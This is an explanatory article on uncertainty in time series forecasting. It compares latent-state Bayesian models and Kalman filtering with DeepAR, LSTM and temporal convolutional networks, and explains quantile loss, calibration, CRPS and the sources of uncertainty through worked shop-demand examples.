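# Neural sequence forecasters and their uncertainty: DeepAR, temporal convolutional networks and latent-state Bayesian models compared

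## What should a forecast say besides a single number?

Time series forecasting estimates future values of a quantity from its recorded past. A time series is a sequence of observations ordered in time, such as the electricity a household uses each hour or the units of a product a shop sells each day. The forecast horizon is the number of steps ahead to predict. Many methods also use covariates, which are further facts about the series or the date, such as the price, the day of the week or a planned promotion. For a covariate to help, the forecaster must know its future values as well as its past ones.

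Statisticians have long modelled time series one at a time. One prominent tool is the latent-state model, in which unobserved quantities such as a level and a trend change randomly over time and generate the data. The Bayesian version assigns probabilities to every unknown quantity. Neural networks instead learn from many past windows, often from thousands of series together. Critics often say that the networks give only point predictions, need much data and are hard to interpret, whereas latent-state Bayesian models quantify uncertainty and show their components. To judge the complaint about point predictions, we need to know what a full forecast contains and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

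### Why the best single number depends on the penalty

A point forecast is a single predicted value for a future time, with no indication of how far off it may be. A forecast distribution gives the probabilities of all possible future values. In *Neural forecasting*, a survey of the field, Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues (2020) distinguish the models by their output. Both take past values and covariates as input, but a point forecast model returns an estimate of each future value, while a probabilistic model returns a conditional probability distribution over those values. They note that the point estimate is most often the mean, but can also be the median or another quantile.

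Suppose a shop stocks a product for which daily demand is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If the penalty for a forecast q is the squared error, the expected penalty is 0.6q² + 0.4(10 − q)², which is smallest at q = 4, the mean. If the penalty is the absolute error, the expected penalty for any q between 0 and 10 is 0.6q + 0.4(10 − q), or 4 + 0.2q, and the best forecast is 0, the median. So two forecasters who know the same thing about demand can give different numbers and both be right, because the best number depends on the penalty. But demand is never equal to the mean, and a shop that stocked the median would have an empty shelf every day.

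Real sales can look like this. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) plots forecasts for items sold by Amazon, and the median forecast for the three slow-selling items is zero most of the time.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) showed that a comparison of forecasters can be badly misleading when the penalty for errors isn't fixed in advance. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process always gave the true conditional mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on mean absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and had by far the lowest absolute percentage error. The optimist did best on relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast. The statistician came first only on squared error. A forecaster with the same knowledge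 who gave the median instead of the mean had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

The choice of penalty matters in practice too. In three of the four business surveys Gneiting cites, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used absolute percentage error, which favours forecasts far below the mean or median. He concludes that forecasts should ideally be distributions, and that anyone who asks for a point forecast should specify either the penalty or the feature of the distribution they want.

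### Quantiles and the stock decision

The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. When the outcome can take only certain values, like demand in the shop, the τ-quantile is the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least τ. Demand is at most 0 with probability 0.6 and at most 10 with probability 1, so the 0.9-quantile is 10.

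Just as squared error leads to the mean, there is a penalty that leads to any chosen quantile. For an outcome y and a forecast q, the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

L(y, q) = (q − y) × (1{y ≤ q} − τ),

where 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. If demand exceeds the forecast, each missing unit costs τ. If demand falls short, each surplus unit costs 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the two costs are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. The expected penalties in the shop come out as follows.

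| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

In the last column, a missed sale costs the shopkeeper nine times as much as an unsold unit, so the shopkeeper should stock 10. If the product spoils overnight and an unsold unit costs nine times as much as a missed sale, the shopkeeper should use the 0.1 quantile and stock nothing. The best stock level changes from 0 to 10 at τ = 0.6, where every level in that range has the same expected cost. A shop whose costs never change could use just the quantile that matches them. If costs differ between products or change with the season, or if several departments use the same forecast, the shop needs the full distribution so that each user can find the quantile that fits their costs.

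### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A prediction interval is a range between two quantiles. For example, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound an 80 per cent interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. If a model's 80 per cent intervals contain only 60 per cent of outcomes, the model is overconfident. Calibration is more general and means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies at any probability level. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, and it can be measured without the outcomes.

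A common summary of calibration is the probabilistic calibration error, or PCE. The evaluator picks a set of quantile levels, usually 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For each level τ the evaluator counts the share of outcomes at or below the predicted τ-quantile, takes the gap between that share and τ, and averages the gaps:

PCE = average over τ of | (share of outcomes at or below the predicted τ-quantile) − τ |.

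If 80 per cent of outcomes lie below the predicted 0.9 quantiles, that level contributes a gap of 0.1. The measure runs from 0 to 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when every predicted quantile lies above its outcome or every one lies below. As a loose guide, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats values under 0.05 as much better than values over 0.15. Most of the pretrained forecasters tested in that paper scored near or below 0.05. These are networks trained on a large mixed collection of series and applied to new ones without further training.

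PCE assumes that outcomes vary continuously, so published scores can mislead when many outcomes share a single value. In the shop example, even the true distribution gets a PCE of 0.23, because 60 per cent of outcomes are exactly zero. The predicted 0.1 quantile is 0, but 60 per cent of days are at or below it instead of 10 per cent. The 80 per cent interval runs from 0 to 10 and covers every day. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists such point masses among its limitations.

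Coverage errors can also cancel when an evaluator pools all forecast horizons. A model may cover too many outcomes one day ahead and too few two weeks ahead, yet show little error overall. The same study therefore computes the error at each horizon separately before averaging, which gives a total at least as large as the pooled error.

### Calibrated and useless

Suppose all the shop's demand comes from a café that orders ten units whenever it holds an event. Events fall on 40 per cent of days, and the café publishes its calendar, which a forecaster can use as a covariate. A forecaster who ignores the calendar and gives a 0.6 probability of no demand and a 0.4 probability of ten units every morning is perfectly calibrated, because those probabilities match the frequencies over a year, but the shopkeeper doesn't learn which days to stock for. A forecaster who reads the calendar is also calibrated,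 and correctly predicts the demand each day.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrate the same contrast with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a current state μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw μ and gave the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster did not use μ and always gave the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The 90 per cent intervals covered 90.0 per cent of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7 per cent for the climatological one, so coverage barely distinguished them. However, the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness "subject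 to calibration", which means that narrow intervals count in a model's favour only if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) distinguish average calibration from individual calibration, a stricter standard that requires the correct quantiles for each input. The forecaster who ignores the café's calendar is calibrated on average but not individually. No finite data set can verify individual calibration without further assumptions, because each exact situation usually occurs only once. Evaluators instead check calibration within subgroups, or measure sharpness alongside average calibration.

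### Scores that combine the two

Many forecasting papers report one score for the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F, where F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most z, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz.

A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error. It also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. Many benchmarks instead use the weighted quantile loss, which adds up the quantile loss at a few levels and divides by the total size of the actual values.

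Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected score by giving the distribution he or she believes. This makes them good for ranking forecasts overall, but they do not measure calibration. In the café example, the forecaster who ignores the calendar has an average CRPS of 2.4 and the one who reads it has 0, although both are calibrated. A third forecaster reads the calendar but always predicts, with complete certainty, one unit too many (11 on event days and 1 on the rest). No outcome falls inside this forecaster's stated intervals, and the PCE is 0.5, the worst possible. Yet the CRPS is 1, far better than the 2.4 of the calibrated forecaster who ignores the calendar. That ranking is sensible for running the shop, but it does not help in deciding whether to trust a stated 90 per cent.

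Chung and colleagues proved in general that for any quantile model that is perfectly calibrated on average on a finite data set, there is another with lower quantile loss at every level and worse calibration. In their synthetic experiment, quantile loss on test data kept falling during training while calibration on the same data got worse. The model they would have selected was sharper than the true noise, so it could not be calibrated. Adler and colleagues found this problem in real glucose readings. The weighted quantile loss closely followed the error of the point forecasts, and ARIMA, a classical statistical model, looked best calibrated by that loss but not by PCE. A low CRPS or weighted quantile loss is therefore weak evidence of calibration unless coverage or PCE is reported with it.

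### Where the uncertainty comes from

A shopkeeper who knows the probability of 0.4 exactly but has no calendar still cannot tell whether tomorrow will bring 0 or 10. The reason is observation noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness in the outcome that remains even if the model is exactly right. The amount of noise depends on the inputs, and in this example the calendar removes all of it. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the model's parameters or weights. It is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

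Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, separate the two for a neural network whose weights W are uncertain. If f(x; W) is the network's prediction from input x and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

variance of the outcome = variance of f(x; W) over the plausible weights + σ².

The first term shrinks as data accumulate and the second does not.

The first term matters more when forecasting a total over many days. Suppose the shop has ten days of records, four of them with sales, so that 0.4 is an estimate with a standard error of about 0.15. The probability of a sale tomorrow, averaged over this uncertainty, is still 0.4. But if the estimate is too low, it is too low for every one of the next 30 days, so the errors add up. Expected demand over those days is 120 units. If the probability were known exactly and the days were independent, the standard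 deviation of the total would be about 27 units. With the ten-day estimate it is about 53, and with a thousand days of records it would be about 27 again. A model that accounts only for noise can therefore give a sound distribution for tomorrow but one that is far too narrow for the month.

Zhu and Laptev add a third source, model misspecification, for cases where the new data come from a different population than the training data. For example, the café might close or start ordering twenty units at a time. More records from before the change would not help, and the variance formula has no term for this source because the formula assumes that the same process generates past and future data.

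### The charge against neural forecasters

Neural networks have often been used to make point forecasts without estimating their uncertainty. According to Benidis and colleagues, most neural forecasting studies of the 1980s and 1990s used networks that produced point forecasts. In *Uncertainty Modelling in Deep Networks*, Brando, Rodríguez-Serrano and colleagues (2018) wrote that the straightforward use of deep learning for tasks like theirs, forecasting bank customers' spending and income for a mobile app, gives a point estimate and ignores the prediction's uncertainty. Zhu and Laptev reported that an earlier neural forecaster gave no information about uncertainty, which led to many false anomaly alerts on holidays.

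Some neural forecasters have produced more than a single number since at least 2017. Salinas and colleagues designed DeepAR, a recurrent network that reads a series one step at a time, to output the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value, such as its mean and standard deviation.

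## How does a latent-state Bayesian model arrive at its uncertainty?

A latent-state model, also called a state space model, treats each observation as a noisy reading of unobserved quantities, which together make up the state. To forecast, the model starts with its current estimate of the state, including the margin of error, and adds the randomness that will build up before the forecast date. It therefore produces a forecast distribution directly.

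### Level, trend and season

In the linear Gaussian version the equations are linear and every random term has a normal distribution. Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, a guide to a forecasting program, gives the two equations:

transition: αₜ₊₁ = Tαₜ + Rηₜ

observation: yₜ = Z′αₜ + εₜ

Here α is the state, y is the observation, η is the random change in the state and ε is the observation noise. The matrix T maps the state to the next time step, R determines which parts of it receive random changes, and Z picks out the parts that add up to the observation. These matrices often contain only zeros and ones, whose positions depend on which components the modeller decides the series has.

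The simplest useful choice is the local-level model, where the state is a single number μ that drifts: μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ and yₜ = μₜ + εₜ. The best forecast is the average of all past values if the level never changes, and the last value if there is no observation noise. Between these extremes, as Scott explains, the best forecast comes from exponential smoothing, which averages past values with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past.

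Modeling a trend requires a second latent quantity, the slope. In *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, Scott and Varian (2013) model today's level as yesterday's level plus yesterday's slope, and let both level and slope drift at random, whereas an ordinary trend line has a fixed slope.

*Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2017) represents a weekly pattern with seven latent numbers, one for each day of the week. On a Monday, only the Monday number enters the forecast, and only that number then changes. In the paper's comparison on five days of one customer's electricity use, fixed hourly effects reproduced the average day, while effects that drift in this way followed the most recent behaviour. A single state can include level, slope and seasonal numbers, whose contributions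 are added together.

### The Kalman filter by hand

The Kalman filter updates its estimate of the state as observations arrive. Lin and Michailidis (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models*, describe the two steps that alternate in any such filter. The filter predicts the next state from the transition equation, then uses Bayes' rule to revise the prediction using the new observation. In the linear Gaussian case, every distribution is normal, so the filter only has to track means and variances.

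In one example, a local-level model of a shop's daily sales has variance 1 for the level's random daily change and variance 4 for the observation noise. The current estimate of the level is 10, with variance 4.

1. Predict the level. The best guess for tomorrow is still 10, but one more day of drift raises its variance to 4 + 1 = 5.
2. Forecast the sales. Observation noise adds another 4, so the forecast distribution is normal with mean 10 and variance 9. Its 80 per cent interval runs from 6.2 to 13.8.
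3. Compute the gain. Sales turn out to be 16, which is 6 more than the forecast. The gain is the share of that surprise that goes into the level. It equals the variance of the predicted level divided by the variance of the forecast, or 5/9.
4. Update the level. The new estimate is 10 + (5/9) × 6 = 13.33, and its variance falls to 5 × (1 − 5/9) = 2.22.

The next one-step forecast has mean 13.33 and variance 2.22 + 1 + 4 = 7.22. The three-step forecast has the same mean, but three days of drift raise its variance to 2.22 + 3 + 4 = 9.22. For states with several components, matrices replace the numbers in the gain and variance formulas, as in *Robust modelling framework for short-term forecasting of global horizontal irradiance* (2022).

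If the day's sales figure is missing, the filter skips steps 3 and 4. The table compares that case with the sale of 16 units and with a freak sale of 60.

| Day's record | Level | Variance of level | Forecast variance, 1 step | Forecast variance, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 13.33 | 2.22 | 7.22 | 9.22 |
| 60 units | 37.78 | 2.22 | 7.22 | 9.22 |
| Missing | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Skipping the update is useful when a recorded zero doesn't reflect demand. An out-of-stock item sells nothing even if customers want it. In an example from Seeger and colleagues, a model that treated such zeros as actual demand predicted almost no demand afterwards. When they treated the same days as missing, the forecast recovered and the intervals widened over the gap.

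The row for 60 units is more worrying. That sale lies almost 17 standard deviations above the forecast, yet the filter ends the day with the same variance as after a sale of 16. With fixed parameters, the variances depend on when observations arrive and not on their values, so a very wrong forecast moves the estimated level but doesn't widen the next interval.

If the model is right, the filter also gives the right uncertainty for totals, because it allows for errors in the level that carry over from day to day. The forecast of total sales over the next three days has variance 46, whereas adding the three daily variances gives only 24.7. In practice, forecasters often simulate possible futures from the model, called sample paths. Each path starts from one draw of the current level and adds drift and noise day by day. The sums of the paths approximate the distribution of the total.

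### Estimated variances and uncertain ones

The example took the variances 1 and 4 as given. In real applications they have to be estimated from the data, usually by maximum likelihood. Lin and Michailidis show that the likelihood of a whole series is the product of its one-step forecast densities, which the filter computes as it runs. An optimiser tries different variances and keeps those that make the recorded data most probable. The forecaster then runs the filter as if those values were certain.

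This procedure applies Bayes' rule to the state but leaves out uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose a short sales history fits drift variances of 0.5 and 2 about equally well, with 0.5 slightly ahead, and the variance of the current level stays at 2.22. The maximum likelihood estimate is then 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 4.6 for sales 30 days ahead. Averaging over both possibilities gives 6.6. For tomorrow's sales, the two standard deviations are nearly the same, at 2.6 and 2.7.

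A full Bayesian treatment does this averaging over all plausible values. It starts from a prior, a distribution expressing the forecaster's beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and combines it with the likelihood to get a posterior. Scott and Varian's version, Bayesian structural time series, places a gamma prior on the inverse of each variance, which works like a small set of imaginary earlier observations. For example, a prior worth ten observations with a guessed variance of 1, followed by ten actual steps whose squares add up to 30, gives a posterior for the variance centred near (10 + 30) / (10 + 10) = 2.

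Nobody observes the steps of the level, so Scott and Varian's program alternates between two random draws. It uses the Kalman filter to draw a complete history of the state given the current variances, then draws new variances given that history. After many rounds, the draws represent the joint posterior of states and parameters. Each draw of the parameters yields a forecast, and together these forecasts form a distribution that includes parameter uncertainty.

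Priors matter most when the history is short. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015) uses a very weak default prior for the trend and seasonal variances, with the sample variance of the series as the prior estimate and a weight of one fiftieth of an observation. When the covariates cover only recent years, Scott and Varian suggest estimating the variances on the full series without covariates and using that posterior as a more informative prior for the shorter period.

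Scott and Varian's model also averages over which covariates to include. A "spike and slab" prior gives every regression coefficient some probability of being exactly zero, so different draws include different covariates. In one test, they estimated a monthly index of American consumer sentiment from its past and from 151 categories of Google searches, with only 100 months of data. The mean error one month ahead was about 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for a simple model that used only the previous value. However, they had fitted the regression coefficients on the whole sample, including the months they were predicting, which biases the comparison in their model's favour. The test also measured only point errors, not the coverage of the model's prediction intervals.

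### Sales that are mostly zero

Normal distributions fit some series badly. For the shop where daily demand is either 0 or 10 units, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance assigns a 21 per cent probability to negative sales.

In *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories*, Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert (2016) built a latent-state model for a large online retailer, where intermittent demand is common. Their first version had only a level, and the 2017 paper added trends and drifting seasonal patterns. The largest data set in the later paper covers 534,884 items, and 83 per cent of its daily records are zero. The model divides each day's outcome into three stages: whether anything sells, whether more than one unit sells, and how many units sell beyond two. Each stage has its own latent state.

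When the observations are not normally distributed, the Kalman filter no longer gives exact answers. Seeger and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable history of the state and fits a normal distribution around it. They find that history by repeatedly running a Kalman smoother, which, unlike the filter, also uses later observations to estimate earlier states. Fitting one stage for a typical item in a set of 39,700 took a little over a second, and the slowest took 10.4 seconds.

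In the public NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories* (2016), a reviewer reasonably asked, "How is the proposed method bayesian?" The method computes a posterior for the state, but it sets the drift variances and regression weights by penalised maximum likelihood. Its forecasts treat these values as known, so they omit most parameter uncertainty. The 2017 paper describes an extension that also infers the regression weights.

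The results are mixed on whether the random latent state helped. Seeger and colleagues' main baseline also produces full distributions for counts but has no random latent state. On monthly demand for 19,874 car parts, the latent-state model's quantile losses were 4 to 8 per cent higher than the baseline's in all four comparisons. On the 39,700 faster-selling items from the online shop, a latent-state model with covariates for holidays, seasons and price changes had a 15 to 27 per cent lower loss than the baseline at the 0.9 quantile. But the baseline had no covariates, and the latent-state model performed about the same as the baseline without them, so most of the gain seems to come from the covariates. Quantile losses also do not show whether the intervals had the right coverage.

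### When the assumed structure is wrong

The uncertainty described so far assumes a given form of model, and the choice of form can greatly affect the forecast intervals. Scott compares two models that use five years of daily values to forecast the S&P 500 share index for the next 360 days. In one model the slope drifts freely, while in the other random changes to the slope fade and it returns to a long-run average. The two gave similar mean forecasts, but the intervals of the freely drifting model were "implausibly wide" and included a small chance that the index would fall almost to zero.

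The reason is that a change in the slope affects every later day. Suppose the daily changes in the slope have one ten-thousandth the variance of the daily changes in the level. Ten days ahead, they add less than 0.3 per cent to the variance from the level's drift. At 360 days, they contribute more than four times as much variance as the level's drift. The modeller can therefore learn very little from short-range forecast errors about whether the slope drifts freely, and has to make an assumption that largely determines the long-range interval.

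Intervals can also be too narrow, which is the more common complaint. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, wrote that forecasters most often compute intervals as if their best-fitting model were true, although it often predicts new data less accurately than its fit to old data suggests. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that 95 per cent intervals from ETS, a family of exponential-smoothing models that statisticians write in latent-state form, covered between 71 and 87 per cent of outcomes.

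The same post lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. A filter with fixed parameters covers only random error. Priors on the variances add parameter uncertainty, and a spike and slab prior adds part of the uncertainty about model choice, namely which covariates to include. Neither accounts for the possibility that a café that buys most of the shop's stock will close next month, unless the modeller has allowed for sudden breaks.

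Even a model with the correct structure can give poor estimates when the data cannot separate drift in the state from observation noise. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations from a simple linear Gaussian model and then fitted the same model to them. In 29.6 per cent of cases, the error in the estimated states was at least 50 per cent larger than with the true parameters. The problem was worst when observation noise exceeded the random changes in the state, which is when people most need such a model. Often the fitted model put the observation noise close to zero and attributed all the variation to changes in the state.

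That mistake can greatly distort the uncertainty of a long forecast. In the worked example, sales change from day to day with variance 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. A model without observation noise would attribute all of this variance to the level, and its forecast variance 30 days ahead would be 270 instead of about 36. Auger-Méthé and colleagues found the estimation problem less apparent in the local-level model than in their main model, where the state tends to return to zero. Using series of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not remove it. A Bayesian fit avoided the cluster of estimates at zero, but its estimates were still often biased.

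### What it costs, and how series can share information

*Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues, 2018) uses a network to set the parameters of a latent-state model. It describes the drawbacks of the classical approach. Someone has to choose the components and covariates, which takes prohibitive labour for large and varied collections of series. The usual method also fits a separate model to each series, so each one needs enough history of its own.

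A small linear Gaussian model needs little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the length of the series but faster with the size of the state. In Seeger and colleagues' method, tripling the number of latent components multiplies the work by about 27, which is one reason they let users group similar hours or days. Full Bayesian inference needs even more computation. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, found that repeated random sampling from the posterior took about 30 times as long as a Laplace approximation on one series. The approximation slightly understated the variance of the future state, but in the wider tests its forecasts were about as good or better. Speed matters because, as Chapados points out, a chain with 1,000 stores and 100,000 products has 100 million series to forecast.

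Latent-state models are often fitted to each series separately, but they don't have to be. Chapados's model has a hierarchical prior. Each store has its own seasonal effects and drift, but these parameters come from distributions that all the stores share and that the model learns from the data. The estimates for a store with a long history therefore depend mostly on its own records, while those for a new store draw on data from the other stores.

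The calculation resembles the Kalman update. Suppose a promotion raises sales by 5 units on average, and the effect varies between stores with variance 1. A new store's few weeks of data give an estimate of 11 with variance 3. The new data get a weight of 1 / (1 + 3), or a quarter, so the combined estimate is 6.5 with variance 0.75. The estimate moves only part of the way from the average towards the store's own data, because a few weeks of sales can be high by chance.

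Chapados tested this on weekly sales of bug spray at 24 stores, keeping the full history for four of them and only the last four observations for the other 20. For those 20, the relative squared error fell from 7.69 with separate models to 4.13 with the hierarchical one, and a likelihood score for the whole forecast distribution also improved. With four weeks of data, a separate model could do little more than predict a constant, while the hierarchical model applied the seasonal pattern from the four stores with full histories. Bug spray probably sells in the same season at most of these stores, which makes this a favourable case for sharing data between them.

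Hierarchical models of this kind remained unusual. In their 2019 paper on the GluonTS forecasting library, Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues write that classical models learn their parameters separately for each series "with some exceptions", and cite Chapados as the example.

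## Why do recurrent and convolutional networks often return only a point forecast?

A neural forecaster is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers train it by cutting past series into windows, comparing its output for each window with the values that followed, and gradually adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. In *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, Lim and Zohren (2020) divide such a network into two parts. An encoder turns the history into a list of numbers, and a decoder computes the forecast from that list alone. Recurrence and convolution are two ways to build the encoder. Whether the forecast includes any estimate of uncertainty depends on the decoder and the loss.

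### Recurrent networks with LSTM cells

A recurrent network goes through the series one step at a time. It keeps a hidden vector h, a list of internal numbers that it recomputes at each step from the previous hidden vector, the new observation y and any covariates x:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, yₜ, xₜ)

The function g has the same weights at every step, so the network can process a series of any length. But simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long series. The training procedure calculates how an early value affects the final loss by multiplying one factor for each step in between. Over 100 steps, factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, so the network learns almost nothing from distant events. Factors of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000, which makes training unstable.

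Long short-term memory cells, or LSTM cells, reduce this problem. Each cell keeps a stored value c in addition to its entry in the hidden vector, and three gates control what happens to it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the cell computes from the previous hidden vector and the new inputs. With a forget gate f, an input gate i, an output gate o and a proposed new value c̃, the update is

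cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the stored value is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the proposed value is 0.8. The new stored value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. With an output gate of 0.6, the entry in the hidden vector is 0.59. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the factors along this path still multiply to 0.37 after 100 steps, so training can pick up the effect of a distant event.

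*Neural Networks for Lorenz Map Prediction* (2019) gives a small, complete example of a network that returns only a point forecast. One layer of 25 LSTM units reads 16 steps, and the output layer computes a single number, the predicted next value, as ŷ = W·h₁₆ + b. This is a weighted sum of the 25 hidden numbers plus a constant, so the output layer has 26 weights, counting the constant.

The type of cell may matter less for forecasting than the training problem suggests. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2019) cites tests by Bianchi and colleagues on short-term electricity load, in which LSTM cells and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler design, performed about equally well. Plain cells without gates performed comparably and trained faster.

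### Temporal convolutional networks

A convolutional network computes weighted sums over a sliding stretch of the series. The standard version for sequences is the temporal convolutional network, or TCN, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, assembled from existing parts. They point out that its core is nearly the same as a speech recognition network from about 30 years earlier. For a series x and a filter with k weights f(0), …, f(k − 1), the output at time s is

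F(s) = f(0)·xₛ + f(1)·xₛ₋d + … + f(k − 1)·xₛ₋₍ₖ₋₁₎d,

where d is the dilation, the gap between the values that the filter uses. The convolution is causal, which means that it uses no value later than s. A filter of size 3 with dilation 1 combines today's sales with those of the two previous days. With dilation 7, it combines the same weekday in three successive weeks. If those three values are 10, 12 and 8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 10.2. As Lim and Zohren note, a single layer of this kind without a nonlinear step is just a classical autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones.

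A TCN stacks many such layers in residual blocks. Each block has two dilated convolutions. After each one, the network replaces negative numbers with zero and, during training only, randomly blanks out some channels to limit overfitting. The block then adds its own input to the result, so its layers only have to learn a correction to that input, which makes deep networks easier to train. (The word "residual" here has nothing to do with forecast errors, which statisticians also call residuals.)

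The receptive field is the number of time steps that can influence one output. A convolution with filter size k and dilation d extends it by (k − 1)d steps, so a block of two convolutions with filter size 3 adds 4d steps. The dilation usually doubles from one block to the next.

| Block | Dilation | Steps added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 29 |
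| 4 | 8 | 32 | 61 |
| 5 | 16 | 64 | 125 |
| 6 | 32 | 128 | 253 |

The same twelve convolutions without dilation would cover only 25 steps. For hourly electricity data, 253 steps is about ten and a half days. The forecast can use the same hour last week, 168 steps back, but not the same hour two weeks ago, 336 steps back. A seventh block with dilation 64 would extend the receptive field to 509 hours. For daily sales, six blocks cover only 253 days, so the network cannot use last December's sales to forecast this December's unless a covariate supplies the information.

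A recurrent network has no such fixed limit, and it needs only the current hidden vector and the new inputs to make its next forecast. A TCN has to keep the raw values of the whole window, but it can process all time steps of a training series in parallel, while a recurrent network must process them one at a time in order.

### What Bai, Kolter and Koltun tested

In 2018 most practitioners treated recurrent networks as the default for sequences. Bai and colleagues compared the TCN with LSTM, GRU and plain recurrent networks on tasks often used to test recurrent networks. Some tasks were artificial, such as repeating ten digits after a long run of zeros, adding two marked numbers in a long list, or recognising a handwritten digit from pixels read one at a time. Others were to predict the next notes in Bach chorales and folk tunes, or the next word or character in English text. Bai and colleagues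 searched for good training settings for the recurrent networks and did little tuning of the TCN.

The TCN had the best score in nine of the eleven comparisons. A GRU was marginally better at adding numbers, and an LSTM was clearly better at predicting words in a small collection of news text. The largest gap was in the digit-repeating task, where the TCN repeated the digits perfectly at every length tested, while the accuracy of an LSTM of the same size fell below 20 per cent on sequences shorter than 50 steps. The recurrent networks' theoretically unlimited memory therefore helped little on this task. More specialised networks still beat the plain TCN by a wide margin on several of the music and text tasks.

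These general sequence benchmarks did not include product demand or electricity load, and none measured the coverage of prediction intervals. Perfect recall of digits over hundreds of steps probably matters little for noisy daily sales, where the last few weeks and the calendar usually contain most of the useful information. The study supports convolution as a good general encoder, but it is not evidence about forecast distributions for sales or load.

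### Where the uncertainty goes missing

*A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* (Chung, Kastner et al., 2015) points out that the internal updates of a standard recurrent network are deterministic, so randomness can enter only through a probability distribution at the output. The same is true of a trained TCN. If the output layer of either network gives one number, the model contains no randomness.

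A deterministic state can still describe uncertainty, so the hidden vector's determinism doesn't explain the point forecast. The Kalman filter is also deterministic. After the sale of 16 units in the earlier example, it always arrives at a level of 13.33 with variance 2.22. These numbers express uncertainty because the model defines one as a mean and the other as a variance. Lim and Zohren compare the filter with recurrent networks directly and describe the recurrent update as an approximation to the filter's prediction and correction steps. A hidden vector could hold the same information, but a single weighted sum turns it into one number with no stated margin of error.

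The loss gives training no reason to do more. For windows that lead to the same forecast ŷ, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (y − ŷ)² = (average of y − ŷ)² + variance of y.

The network's weights affect the forecast ŷ but not the variance of the outcomes. Compare a shop that sells exactly 4 units every day with one that sells 0 on 60 per cent of days and 10 on the rest. Both have mean sales of 4, but the variances are 0 and 24. Training adjusts the forecast using the slope of the average squared error, which is 2(ŷ − 4) for both shops. It therefore pushes both forecasts to 4, and nothing in the output shows which shop's sales vary. *Beyond MSE* (2025) states more generally that a network that minimises squared error fits the conditional mean and supports only point estimates.

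Training with absolute error moves the forecast toward the median instead, which is 4 for the steady shop and 0 for the other. Neither number measures how far off the forecast may be.

Under squared error, a network that has learned nothing useful does best by always predicting the average answer. Bai and colleagues' results on the adding task give an example. The correct answer is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average answer is 1. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of about 0.167, and the plain recurrent network did no better, at 0.177.

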